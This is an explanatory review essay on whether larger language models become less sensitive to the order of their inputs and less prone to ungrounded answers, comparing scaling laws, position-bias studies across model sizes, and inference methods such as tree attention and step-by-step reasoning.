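# Does scaling language models remove order sensitivity and grounding failures, and how much depends on inference design?

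## The two failures and the three claims about scale

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program predicts the next piece of a text well. Much of the progress of recent years has come from making these programs bigger and training them on more text. Bigger models score higher on most tests, but two kinds of error have persisted. A model can change its answer when someone rearranges the same input, and it can state things that neither the facts nor the text it was given support. It is still unclear how far increasing size removes these errors and how much an operator can reduce them by running the same model differently.

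*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) gives an example of the first error. A question about the title of a Freida Pinto film got three different answers when the same evidence was presented in three orders, and only one answer was right.

The second error turned up often when the BBC and 21 other public broadcasters put news questions to AI assistants in 2025. Asked "Should I worry about the bird flu?", ChatGPT said that places such as Shropshire and parts of Dorset had set up prevention zones in which poultry had to stay indoors. According to the BBC's evaluator, quoted in the broadcasters' *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), all of England, Scotland and Wales lay in a prevention zone, Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors, and the BBC article that ChatGPT cited did not contain the claim. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025)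 found a significant issue in 45% of 2,709 responses. That figure also covers missing context and poor links, so it is not a rate of invented facts, and it describes only the free versions of the assistants as they were in May and June 2025.

### Tokens, parameters, training and inference

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Model size means the number of parameters. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly a thousandfold range. Most companies with closed models do not disclose their models'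 size, so studies of those models use measured capability instead, which also reflects better data and better training.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the actual continuation more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text is not labeled true or false. The model gets only examples of fluent language. Later stages train it to follow instructions, and sometimes to reason at length before answering.

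Inference is the use of a trained model with its parameters fixed. The model receives its input as a single sequence, so answer options or retrieved documents must appear in some order even when the order means nothing. Most models also use causal attention, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it.

### Order sensitivity and its measures

Order sensitivity is a change in the answer when parts of the input are reordered but the meaning stays the same. To keep the meaning the same, Paruchuri and colleagues dropped 52 of the 70 questions in one multi-image test because the question or its options referred to images by position, so a different answer after shuffling would be reasonable. They also compared the content of the chosen option rather than its letter, because the correct letter changes when the options move.

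The opposite property is order invariance. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, studied models that return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. For a question $x$, an option $a$ and any two orders $\pi$ and $\pi'$, full invariance requires

$$p(a \mid x, \pi) = p(a \mid x, \pi').$$

In practice they accept a weaker condition, that the top-ranked option stays the same even if the probabilities shift. Li and colleagues use a still weaker one, that the average score over the whole test set stays roughly the same under each order. A model can meet this condition even if its answers to individual questions change with the order.

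Their measure is therefore the position gap, which is the model's accuracy with the correct item in its best position minus its accuracy with that item in its worst position. Worst-case accuracy, one of the measures Liu and colleagues use, is the share of questions the model answers correctly under every order tested.

Flip rate comes in two versions. Paruchuri and colleagues ask each question in six orders and count it as flipped if any answer differs from the others (the any-flip version). Liu and colleagues measure the share of pairs of orders whose answers disagree (the pairwise version). If five of six orders give one answer and the sixth gives another, the question scores 1 on the any-flip version but 0.33 on the pairwise version, because 5 of the 15 pairs disagree. The any-flip rate never falls as a tester adds orders, so two any-flip rates are comparable only if they use the same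 number of orders.

A small example shows how much these measures can differ. A model answers ten two-option questions twice each, once with the right option first and once with it second.

| Questions | Right option first | Right option second | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | correct | wrong | yes |
| 4 | wrong | correct | yes |
| 2 | correct | correct | no |
| All 10 | 6 correct | 6 correct | 8 change |

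Accuracy is 60% in both positions, so the position gap is zero. Yet 80% of the answers flip, and worst-case accuracy is 20%. The model picks whichever option comes first on four questions and whichever comes second on four others, so the two biases cancel in the average.

Over the same set of orders, the position gap can never exceed the any-flip rate, because a question contributes to a difference in accuracy only if its answer changes. A large gap therefore proves order sensitivity, but a small gap does not rule it out. A low flip rate does not prove that a model is accurate either, since a model that picks the same wrong option in every order never flips.

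Some flips aren't caused by order. Many systems give varying answers to the same input, even at temperature zero, where the software should always pick the most probable token. Paruchuri and colleagues estimated this noise for two models by running one order six times. On a test with medical images, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 3% of questions when the order stayed fixed and on 10% when it varied. Gemini-Flash 3 changed its answer on 10% and 14%, respectively, so most of its apparent order sensitivity on that test could be noise.

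### Grounding failures and the word "hallucination"

A grounding failure is an output that isn't supported by what it should be based on. It can be an invented fact. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. It can also be a statement that is unfaithful to supplied text. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for the two countries' failure to act against fentanyl trafficking. The bird-flu answer is both kinds of failure, because it is false and does not appear in the cited article.

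An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source, or faithful but false. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and a user who asks where they took place according to the document. "Paris" would be true but unfaithful. The broadcasters' toolkit has a real case of the opposite. Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join, which accurately reported a 2023 news story but was out of date by 2025. Copilot needed a newer source to get this right, and following the old one more closely would not have helped.

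Most of the literature calls all of this "hallucination", a word without a stable meaning. OpenAI uses it for plausible but false statements, which covers only invented facts. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination, which correspond well to the two forms above. The older terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, are more confusing. Both originally described kinds of unfaithfulness to a source document, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the document, and an extrinsic one adds something the document cannot confirm.

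Bang and colleagues keep the terms but redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data. Their example is a chatbot that describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. They don't count an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong only because the facts have changed since the training data was collected. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, they consider the answer outdated, not hallucinated. Under OpenAI's wording, it would seem to be a hallucination. Two benchmarks can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same model outputs because they define hallucination differently.

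### Three levels of inference design

Inference design is the set of choices about how to run a trained model. These include the layout of the input, the number of runs, whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought), whether a search system fetches documents for it, and what checks the output. Some of these choices involve the model's internals more than others.

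The shallowest methods change a frozen model's input or process its output without altering its computation. They include retrieval, answer checking, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and ensembling over orders, which means asking the same question in several orders and combining the answers. Averaging over all orders makes the result exactly order-invariant, but four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so this is impractical for long lists.

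An operator can also change a model's computation without changing its weights. Tree attention, for example, alters the attention mask, the table that fixes which tokens can draw on which others. Each option can then draw on the question and its own text but not on the other options. The options become parallel branches of a shared context, so their order cannot matter. Liu and colleagues applied tree attention to a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary mask. Order sensitivity disappeared, and average accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

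The deepest changes alter the architecture and require training. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with tree attention in place, its average accuracy matched that of the ordinary version, so the 1.1-point drop apparently came from running a model with a mask it had not been trained with. Tree attention therefore involves both inference and training, because the mask governs how the model runs but the full benefit depends on how the model learned. The same is true of reasoning models. A user can decide how long the model reasons, but training gave it the ability to use the extra length, so the whole gain over an ordinary model cannot be credited to inference. Showing a model its training questions in shuffled orders is purely a training change, since the finished model runs exactly as before.

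### Three claims that need different evidence

People who write about scale and reliability often conflate three claims: that scale reduces order sensitivity and grounding failures, that scale eliminates them, and that inference design matters as much as scale.

The reduction claim is that failures become less frequent as models grow. The strongest support would come from models that share data and training methods but differ in size, tested on the same questions with the same prompts, if failures fell by more than the noise floor as parameters increased. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models do show much less position bias, though their comparison spans several families. A failure rate that stayed flat or rose with size would count against the claim, at least for the task tested. *When Less is More* (2026) reports a rising one. Models of 0.6 to 90 billion parameters were trained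 to compress passages into a short numerical code, from which another model rebuilt the text. The largest compressors preserved details less well than small ones, and "blue-banded bee" could come back as "honey bee". Compression is an unusual task, and the result does not carry over to ordinary question answering, but it does rule out an unqualified claim that scale reduces failures.

Elimination is a far stronger claim than reduction, and a single large model that still fails above the noise floor refutes elimination for models of that size. Paruchuri and colleagues found a rank correlation of about −0.95 between capability and flip rate across 18 models, but the best model still flipped in 13.4% of cases. To the extent that capability tracks size, this result supports reduction and is evidence against elimination. Elimination is hard to confirm even in principle. A model that never fails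 on 200 questions could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, by the usual 95% bound, and no dataset in that audit had more than 200 questions.

Tests also cannot establish what a still larger model would do, so claims about one need a separate argument. For invented facts, OpenAI argues that accuracy will stay below 100% at any model size because some questions have no answer that a model could work out or look up. OpenAI does not conclude that invented facts are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Preventing them then depends on abstention, which greater size may not bring about. A small model that knows no Māori can easily say so, whereas a model that knows some has to judge how reliable its answer is.

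The claim that inference design matters "as much as" size has no definite meaning until both effects are measured in the same unit, such as accuracy points. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model lost only about three points less to reordering than a 2.2-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks. Tree attention removed the reordering loss in a 1.7-billion-parameter model but lowered its average accuracy by 1.1 points. By this measure, design matters much more than size, although the 27-billion and 2.2-billion models come from different developers and surely differ in other ways too.

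Comparisons of how often models invent facts have to count errors and abstentions separately, because accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports 24% accuracy for its older model o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 26%, because the newer model declined to answer about half of them.

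Computation is the other candidate. The computation in one run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses, so one run at 27 billion parameters takes about as much as twelve runs at 2.2 billion, enough to ask a question in twelve orders. To support the claim, a study would have to compare larger models with repeated runs of smaller ones, using the same computation on the same questions, and find similar reductions in failures. If the larger model reduced failures more at every budget, the claim would be wrong. A fair comparison also depends on how many questions the model will answer, because a developer pays for training once, while an operator pays for extra runs on every question.

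A design change may also not be equivalent to the same increase in size for every model. Paruchuri and colleagues had models rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering a set of medical questions. Gemini-Pro 3.1 then flipped on 18% of the questions, down from 30%, while the less capable Gemini-Flash 3 flipped on 30%, up from 26%.

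## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

Much of the confidence that larger models will fail less rests on scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs and use to predict a model's average prediction error from its size, training data or the computation used to train it. These formulas have predicted average error well, but average error doesn't measure order sensitivity or grounding.

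### The fitted laws

Researchers call the average error the loss. For each token of a test text, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithm of these probabilities:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

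Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, with enough data, loss falls as a power of the parameter count $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}.$$

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. The formula predicts a loss that keeps falling toward zero as models grow, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before it gets there. They advised developers to use extra computation mostly for larger models and only a little for more data.

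Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 training tokens per parameter. As a test they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same computing budget as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Their law is

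$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. $A$ and $B$ set the size of those two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as model size and data grow. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

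Suppose a developer keeps the data at 1.4 trillion tokens and goes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters:

$$L(7\text{B}) \approx 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.163 \approx 2.04$$

$$L(70\text{B}) \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers the loss by about 5%. This raises the geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token from about 13.1% to 14.4%. An infinitely large model trained on the same data would still have a loss of 1.85.

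These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph and refitted the formula. They got $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to distort the predictions. With the new constants, the same tenfold increase takes the loss from 2.07 to 1.97. The predicted gain hardly changes, but the remaining distance to the floor falls from about 0.25 to 0.16. The recommended 20 tokens per parameter did not change either. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that it holds even though the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%.

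Extrapolation is much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as those found by the standard method. At 300 times the largest training budget in the data, the resulting estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

Developers also now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but a company with many users would rather train a small model for longer because it is cheaper to run. Newer scaling laws, such as the one in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), include the compute used for repeated sampling at answer time. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) covers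 257 models. Among those that use all their parameters for every token, the median ratio was about 6,800 below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 from 1 to 10 billion, and 210 from 10 to 100 billion. At those ratios, a 5-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model would each have seen 5 or 6 trillion tokens. Released models of different sizes therefore differ in roughly the way that a comparison at fixed data assumes.

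The formula is least accurate when model size and data are badly out of proportion. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) found errors of several percent in such cases, about as large as the gain from the tenfold increase above. The paper traced these errors to the assumption that size and data act independently. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power $k$ lets size and data interact, which cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

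### Why a lower loss guarantees neither property

The loss compares a model's prediction with one continuation of each input, as written. A quiz in the test text lists its options in a single order, and the loss does not compare the model's answer under that order with its answer under another. A model can therefore lower its loss without becoming any more order-invariant. Many reordered versions of an input never occur in the text, so the loss does not constrain how the model responds to them.

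Even an ideal predictor, with a loss of exactly $E$, could be order-sensitive. If quiz writers put the right answer third more often than chance, the best prediction gives the third option extra probability whenever the content of the question doesn't determine the answer. Reordering the options can then change which one the predictor chooses. Position adds no information when the content does determine the answer, so order sensitivity should shrink as models learn more but persist on questions where their predictions remain uncertain.

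The average loss also barely reflects performance on rare tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a question whose options can be reordered, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The overall loss falls by $\ln(0.99/0.5)/10{,}000$, or about 0.00007. The tenfold increase in size lowered it by about 0.1, over a thousand times as much. The loss curve would therefore look about the same whether a model became nearly perfect on such questions or made no progress on them.

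Grounding is missing for a different reason, which is that a likely continuation need not be a supported one. If an article misreports the study it cites, a model lowers its loss by predicting the misreport. After the words "her dissertation was titled", text nearly always continues with a title, so a good predictor produces a title even if nothing it has learned determines which one. (Why models still guess after further training is a question for the section on invented facts.)

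Lower loss usually comes with better answers. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 collections of text in one comparison and scored higher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. The two tied in two subjects, and Gopher led by 2.4 to 5 points in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios, though some of those gaps may be chance. To learn how often lower loss comes with fewer failures of a particular kind, researchers have to measure those failures.

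### A ceiling set by the visible context

In the scaling laws $E$ is just a fitted constant. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives it an interpretation and derives a limit on reliability from it. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the desired output and $C$ any relevant information that the input lacks. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty that the input resolves:

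$$R^{*} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

If a question has four equally likely answers and the input rules out two, the uncertainty falls from two bits to one and $R^{*}$ is 0.5. No model can exceed the ceiling, whatever its parameter count. A model computes its output from $X$, so by the data-processing inequality the output cannot carry more information about $Y$ than $X$ does.

Majumdar then splits the shortfall into two parts:

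$$1 - R^{*} = \delta_r + \delta_u.$$

The resolvable gap $\delta_r$ comes from information that exists but is missing from the input, such as what a shop has in stock today. Retrieval, tools or a fuller prompt can supply it. The subjective gap $\delta_u$ comes from tasks with no determinate right answer, such as choosing the best ending for a story. Extra context can raise the ceiling by at most $\delta_r$. In the corresponding scaling law, the loss is $H(Y \mid X)$ plus the larger of the size term and the data term. More parameters and data can shrink only those two terms. More context can remove some of the remaining error, but the rest is irreducible.

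The theorem is sound, but $R^{*}$ measures a share of information, not accuracy. Suppose the right answer is "yes" 90% of the time and the input gives no clue about which cases are exceptions. $R^{*}$ is then zero, yet a model that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time. Majumdar also acknowledges that no one can observe $R^{*}$ directly. In the supporting data, scores on most writing benchmarks have leveled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics scores that have leveled off did so near the maximum. That fits the theory, but noisy grading of writing could produce the same pattern.

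The assumption that a model has access only to $X$ is a bigger problem, at least for facts. Majumdar treats missing world knowledge as absent context, which retrieval can supply. But models also store facts in their parameters. If facts are fixed, then "What is the capital of France?" already determines its answer, the ceiling is 1, and a wrong answer is a failure of size or training. If facts instead count as unknowns, training has given the model information about many of them, which violates the proof's requirement that the model's internal state be independent of $C$. Either way, larger models can close part of the gap that the theory seems to attribute to missing context. Only context can supply facts that were not in the training text, which are mostly recent or private.

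Majumdar also argues that reliability falls as answers get longer. If every token has at least a 0.1% chance of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct at most 37% of the time. This result assumes that later tokens never repair an earlier mistake, so it does not apply to a model that corrects errors in its reasoning.

The scaling law has weaker support than the ceiling. Majumdar presents the sum used by Hoffmann and colleagues as the special case in which the size and data terms are equal. But two equal terms add up to twice their maximum, so the two formulas can agree on exponents but not on constants. Videau and colleagues found that increasing size and data together helps more than increasing either alone, which loosely fits a law governed by the scarcer resource. However, they found this interaction across their whole grid of models, not just where the two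 terms balance.

The ceiling implies that missing information never forces a model to change its answer when the options are reordered, though Majumdar does not draw this conclusion. Reordering the options without changing the meaning removes no information, so every order has the same ceiling. If the input leaves two answers equally likely, a model that has to answer will sometimes be wrong, but it can still choose between them by their content and make the same choice in every order.

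### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling occurs when larger models do worse than smaller ones. The best-known early examples came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, whose results appeared in 2023. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the prize collected text tasks on which performance fell with size. The prize's organizers identified several causes, including strong priors that override the prompt, imitation of undesirable patterns in the training text, and distractors. Imitation is expected from the loss, since a model that predicts text better also predicts the mistakes in it better. Another group tested a wider range of models and found that many of the curves were U-shaped, with performance recovering at the largest sizes. Giving a worked example in the prompt or using step-by-step reasoning also fixed some of the failures.

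The prize tasks were selected because they showed inverse scaling, so they cannot be used to estimate how common it is. Saxena and colleagues looked for it in ordinary benchmarks for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They gave 29,386 questions to 19 models from four families, ranging from roughly 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, and compared every pair of models within a family on each category of question. They counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one in a category of at least 20 questions.

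| Pairs compared | Comparisons | Smaller model ahead by 5 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs in a family | 10,434 | 375 | 3.6% |
| Larger model has at least twice the total parameters | 9,768 | 326 | 3.3% |
| Larger model uses at least twice the parameters per token | 8,214 | 239 | 2.9% |
| Smallest against largest | 666 | 9 | 1.4% |

The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of all comparisons, about 20 times as often as the smaller one was ahead by five or more. The rest were ties or narrower leads for the smaller model. Inverse scaling is therefore uncommon in these data, and it becomes rarer as the size gap grows. Most of the affected curves go up and down rather than declining steadily.

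Chance surely produced some of the 375 cases. Only 133 pass an uncorrected significance test at the 5% level, and the researchers picked the cases from the same data used for the test. Others are harder to dismiss. On puzzles that ask which image piece completes a picture, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model got 84% right and the 32-billion-parameter one got 62%. Thirteen categories showed the effect in at least three model families. The strongest cases from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, persisted under every reordering of the answer options the researchers tried, so a lucky option order does not explain them. But models within a family can differ in their image encoders and training data, so parameter count may not be the cause.

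When Saxena and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, 96 of the 375 cases remained and 101 reversed. Some shrinkage is inevitable when researchers retest cases they chose for being extreme. In 251 cases the smaller model also lost accuracy, which accounts for part of the change.

In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) investigated which errors do not respond to scale at all. They tested 26 vision-language models, with language components of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on images resized to resolutions from 224 pixels to 8K. They tracked each question across every size and resolution in a model series, which gave 19,890 trajectories, and accuracy averaged below 20% in 30.7% of them. In this group, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of only 0.014 between the quarter of settings that used the least compute and the quarter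 that used the most, compared with 0.239 for questions of medium difficulty. Gains and losses within the group partly offset each other, as 32.1% of its trajectories gained more than 0.05 and 27.8% lost more than 0.05.

The 30.7% is not an estimate of permanent failure, because sorting questions by average accuracy puts those that never improve into the bottom group by construction, but can also put questions there that only the largest model answers. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. In the study by Saxena and colleagues, human reviewers judged 15.7% of a sample of disputed questions to be ambiguous or badly labeled. Missing image detail may also explain some of the failures, but it cannot easily explain them all. Raising the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels gave the language component of the QwenVL models at least 34 times as many image tokens, yet accuracy on many questions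 still did not improve.

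## Average position effects in models of different sizes

Researchers measure position effects by moving parts of the input and comparing accuracy. In these studies, most of the improvement from increasing model size occurs among very small models. On exam questions, increasing size often helps less than letting a model reason before it answers.

### Reordered examples

The early evidence came from few-shot prompts, which put a few solved examples before the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-3's accuracy could vary by tens of percentage points when only the order of the examples changed. In 2022 Lu and colleagues found that reordering the examples could take a model from close to guessing to close to the best known results on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than almost any other language model of its time, so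 size alone did not remove order sensitivity.

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of example order with the effect of the choice of examples. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5 nano. For each task they built ten sets of examples, put each set in ten random orders and measured accuracy on 500 questions. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 points across orders and 2.25 points across sets of examples, only 14% more. A good order for one task was also of little use on another. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did about as well as a random order on a second set.

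The table gives the standard deviation across orders, in accuracy points, for four families of models.

| Family | Smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 2.23; 1.5B: 1.34; 3B: 1.29; 7B: 1.19 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 2.04; 9B: 1.15 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 1.84; 3B: 1.52; 8B: 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 1.5B: 3.62; 7B: 2.87 |

Larger models are less sensitive to order in every family but Llama 3, and two datasets, DBpedia and a test on news locations, account for that exception. Without them, the Llama sensitivity figures fall with size from 1.98 to 1.61 to 1.26, as in the other families. On DBpedia, where a model sorts short texts into 14 classes, the 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 33% accuracy, and the best of 128 orders raised it to 64%. The 3-billion-parameter Llama averaged 78% on the same task. GPT-5 nano, whose size OpenAI does not disclose, scored 2.34 and was more sensitive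 to order than 11 of the 14 open models.

### Position gaps from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters

The widest comparison by size is the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which measured position gaps in eight models. They asked about 14,000 English MMLU questions four times each, with the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn. They did the same with 1,425 questions in each of Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. In a separate test, they gave the models 20 documents and placed the only one containing the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. That test used 500 questions in each language except Japanese.

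On the English questions, the models either answered directly or reasoned step by step, each with and without five solved examples. The table shows position gaps in accuracy points. The three middle columns come from prompts without examples, and the last two are averages over languages.

| Model | English, average of four prompts | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Other languages, step by step | Documents |
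|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20.7 | 15.3 | 5.1 | 18.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.4 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 30B (mixture of experts) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 235B (mixture of experts) | 6.6 | 12.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 685B | 4.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4, 1.6T | 4.6 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
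| GPT-5.2, size undisclosed | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

In English, Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models show much less position bias holds mainly for models up to 8 billion parameters. The gap falls from 20.7 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 5.4 at 8 billion. Above that, it varies between 3.8 and 8.2 points with no steady trend, and the 1.6-trillion-parameter model's gap is less than one point smaller than the 8-billion model's.

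Even the early fall depends heavily on one result. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model saw five solved examples and answered directly, its accuracy dropped by 56.9 points as the correct option moved from A to B. Without that condition, the two smallest models average 8.6 and 5.1 points. The examples may have caused part of the drop, because their correct answers may not be spread evenly over the four letters. Adding examples also raised the gap from 8.6 to 19.8 points in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 1.6 to 10.1 points in DeepSeek-V3.2.

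The gap shrinks more consistently with model size when the models reason step by step. Within the Qwen3 family, the gap without examples then falls with each increase in model size, from 5.1 points to 2.7 over a roughly 138-fold increase in parameters. With direct answers, the 235-billion-parameter model has a gap of 12.1 points, almost twice that of the 8-billion-parameter model.

Most gaps are wider outside English. The smallest model's gap averages 18.1 points in the other four languages, compared with 5.1 in English under the same prompt. Larger models tend to have smaller gaps in these languages too, and DeepSeek-V4's averages 2.6 points. But the averages hide some very large gaps in single languages. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 has a gap of 2.6 points in Chinese and 29.5 in Arabic. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese but no more than 6.0 in any other language, so testing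 it only in Spanish, where its gap is 4.1, would not have revealed the problem.

In the document test, the average gap between the best and worst positions falls from 8.0 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 4.1 at 8 billion, then stays between 2.2 and 4.1 for larger models. Differences among the larger models may be noise. With 500 questions per position, two points amount to ten questions, and because the gap can't be negative, random variation alone will produce some gap. Li and colleagues did not rerun identical inputs to measure this variation. The English multiple-choice results are more reliable because they use far more questions.

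Most models did best when the right document came at the beginning or the end. In earlier work on this "lost in the middle" effect, GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. Even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a gap of only 3.5 points in English, though the two tests used different questions. Li and colleagues also chose the 19 other documents at random, which makes them easier to ignore than the related but wrong documents a search engine returns.

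Longer inputs are probably harder. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on mathematics and science problems placed at different positions in long stretches of filler text. It reports that accuracy can drop sharply when the problem moves away from the end of the input. None of the 11 popular long-context benchmarks it examined controlled task position, filler type and input length together.

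### Reasoning before the answer

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the English position gap of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 15.3 to 5.1 points. That is smaller than the 8.1-point gap of DeepSeek-V4 answering directly, even though DeepSeek-V4 has over 900 times as many parameters. Across all eight models, the average gap fell from about 8 points to about 3.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rose from 1.6 to 3.4 and GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6. When the prompt included five examples, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's gap from 2.2 to 8.1 points.

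Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less sensitive to position on both multiple-choice questions and documents. DeepSeek-V4 already showed little bias on the multiple-choice questions without thinking, and it was less accurate on them with thinking than without. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias, but their evidence comes from only two models, both from one developer.

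To see why thinking helped, the researchers examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without it. In about 38% of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In another 28%, it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. The rest had no clear explanation. Written reasoning lets a model compare items after it has read all of them. This may also partly make up for causal attention, which prevents a model from using later text when it processes earlier text (the section on the inside of the network covers this mechanism).

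*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) is also weaker evidence of immunity to position effects than it appears. It tested eight reasoning models on questions from the American law school admission test and found that shuffling the answer choices had no meaningful effect on performance. If the original and shuffled versions both spread the correct answers across the five letters, a preference for one letter affects average accuracy about equally in each, so comparing the averages may not reveal it. Six of the eight models also scored between 92% and 100%, which left few errors for position to influence.

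*More Thinking, More Bias*, by contrast, found that answers with longer reasoning showed more position bias in 12 of 13 reasoning configurations, according to NeuronFeed's *Research shows AI reasoning models develop stronger position bias*. The study used MMLU and two science benchmarks, and the configurations included the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and distilled models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The correlations between reasoning length and position bias ranged from 0.11 to 0.41 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

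These correlations contradict the results of Li and colleagues less directly than the title suggests, because they compare long reasoning with short reasoning, whereas Li and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. A model could show less bias on average when it reasons and still show most of its remaining bias on the questions it reasons about longest.

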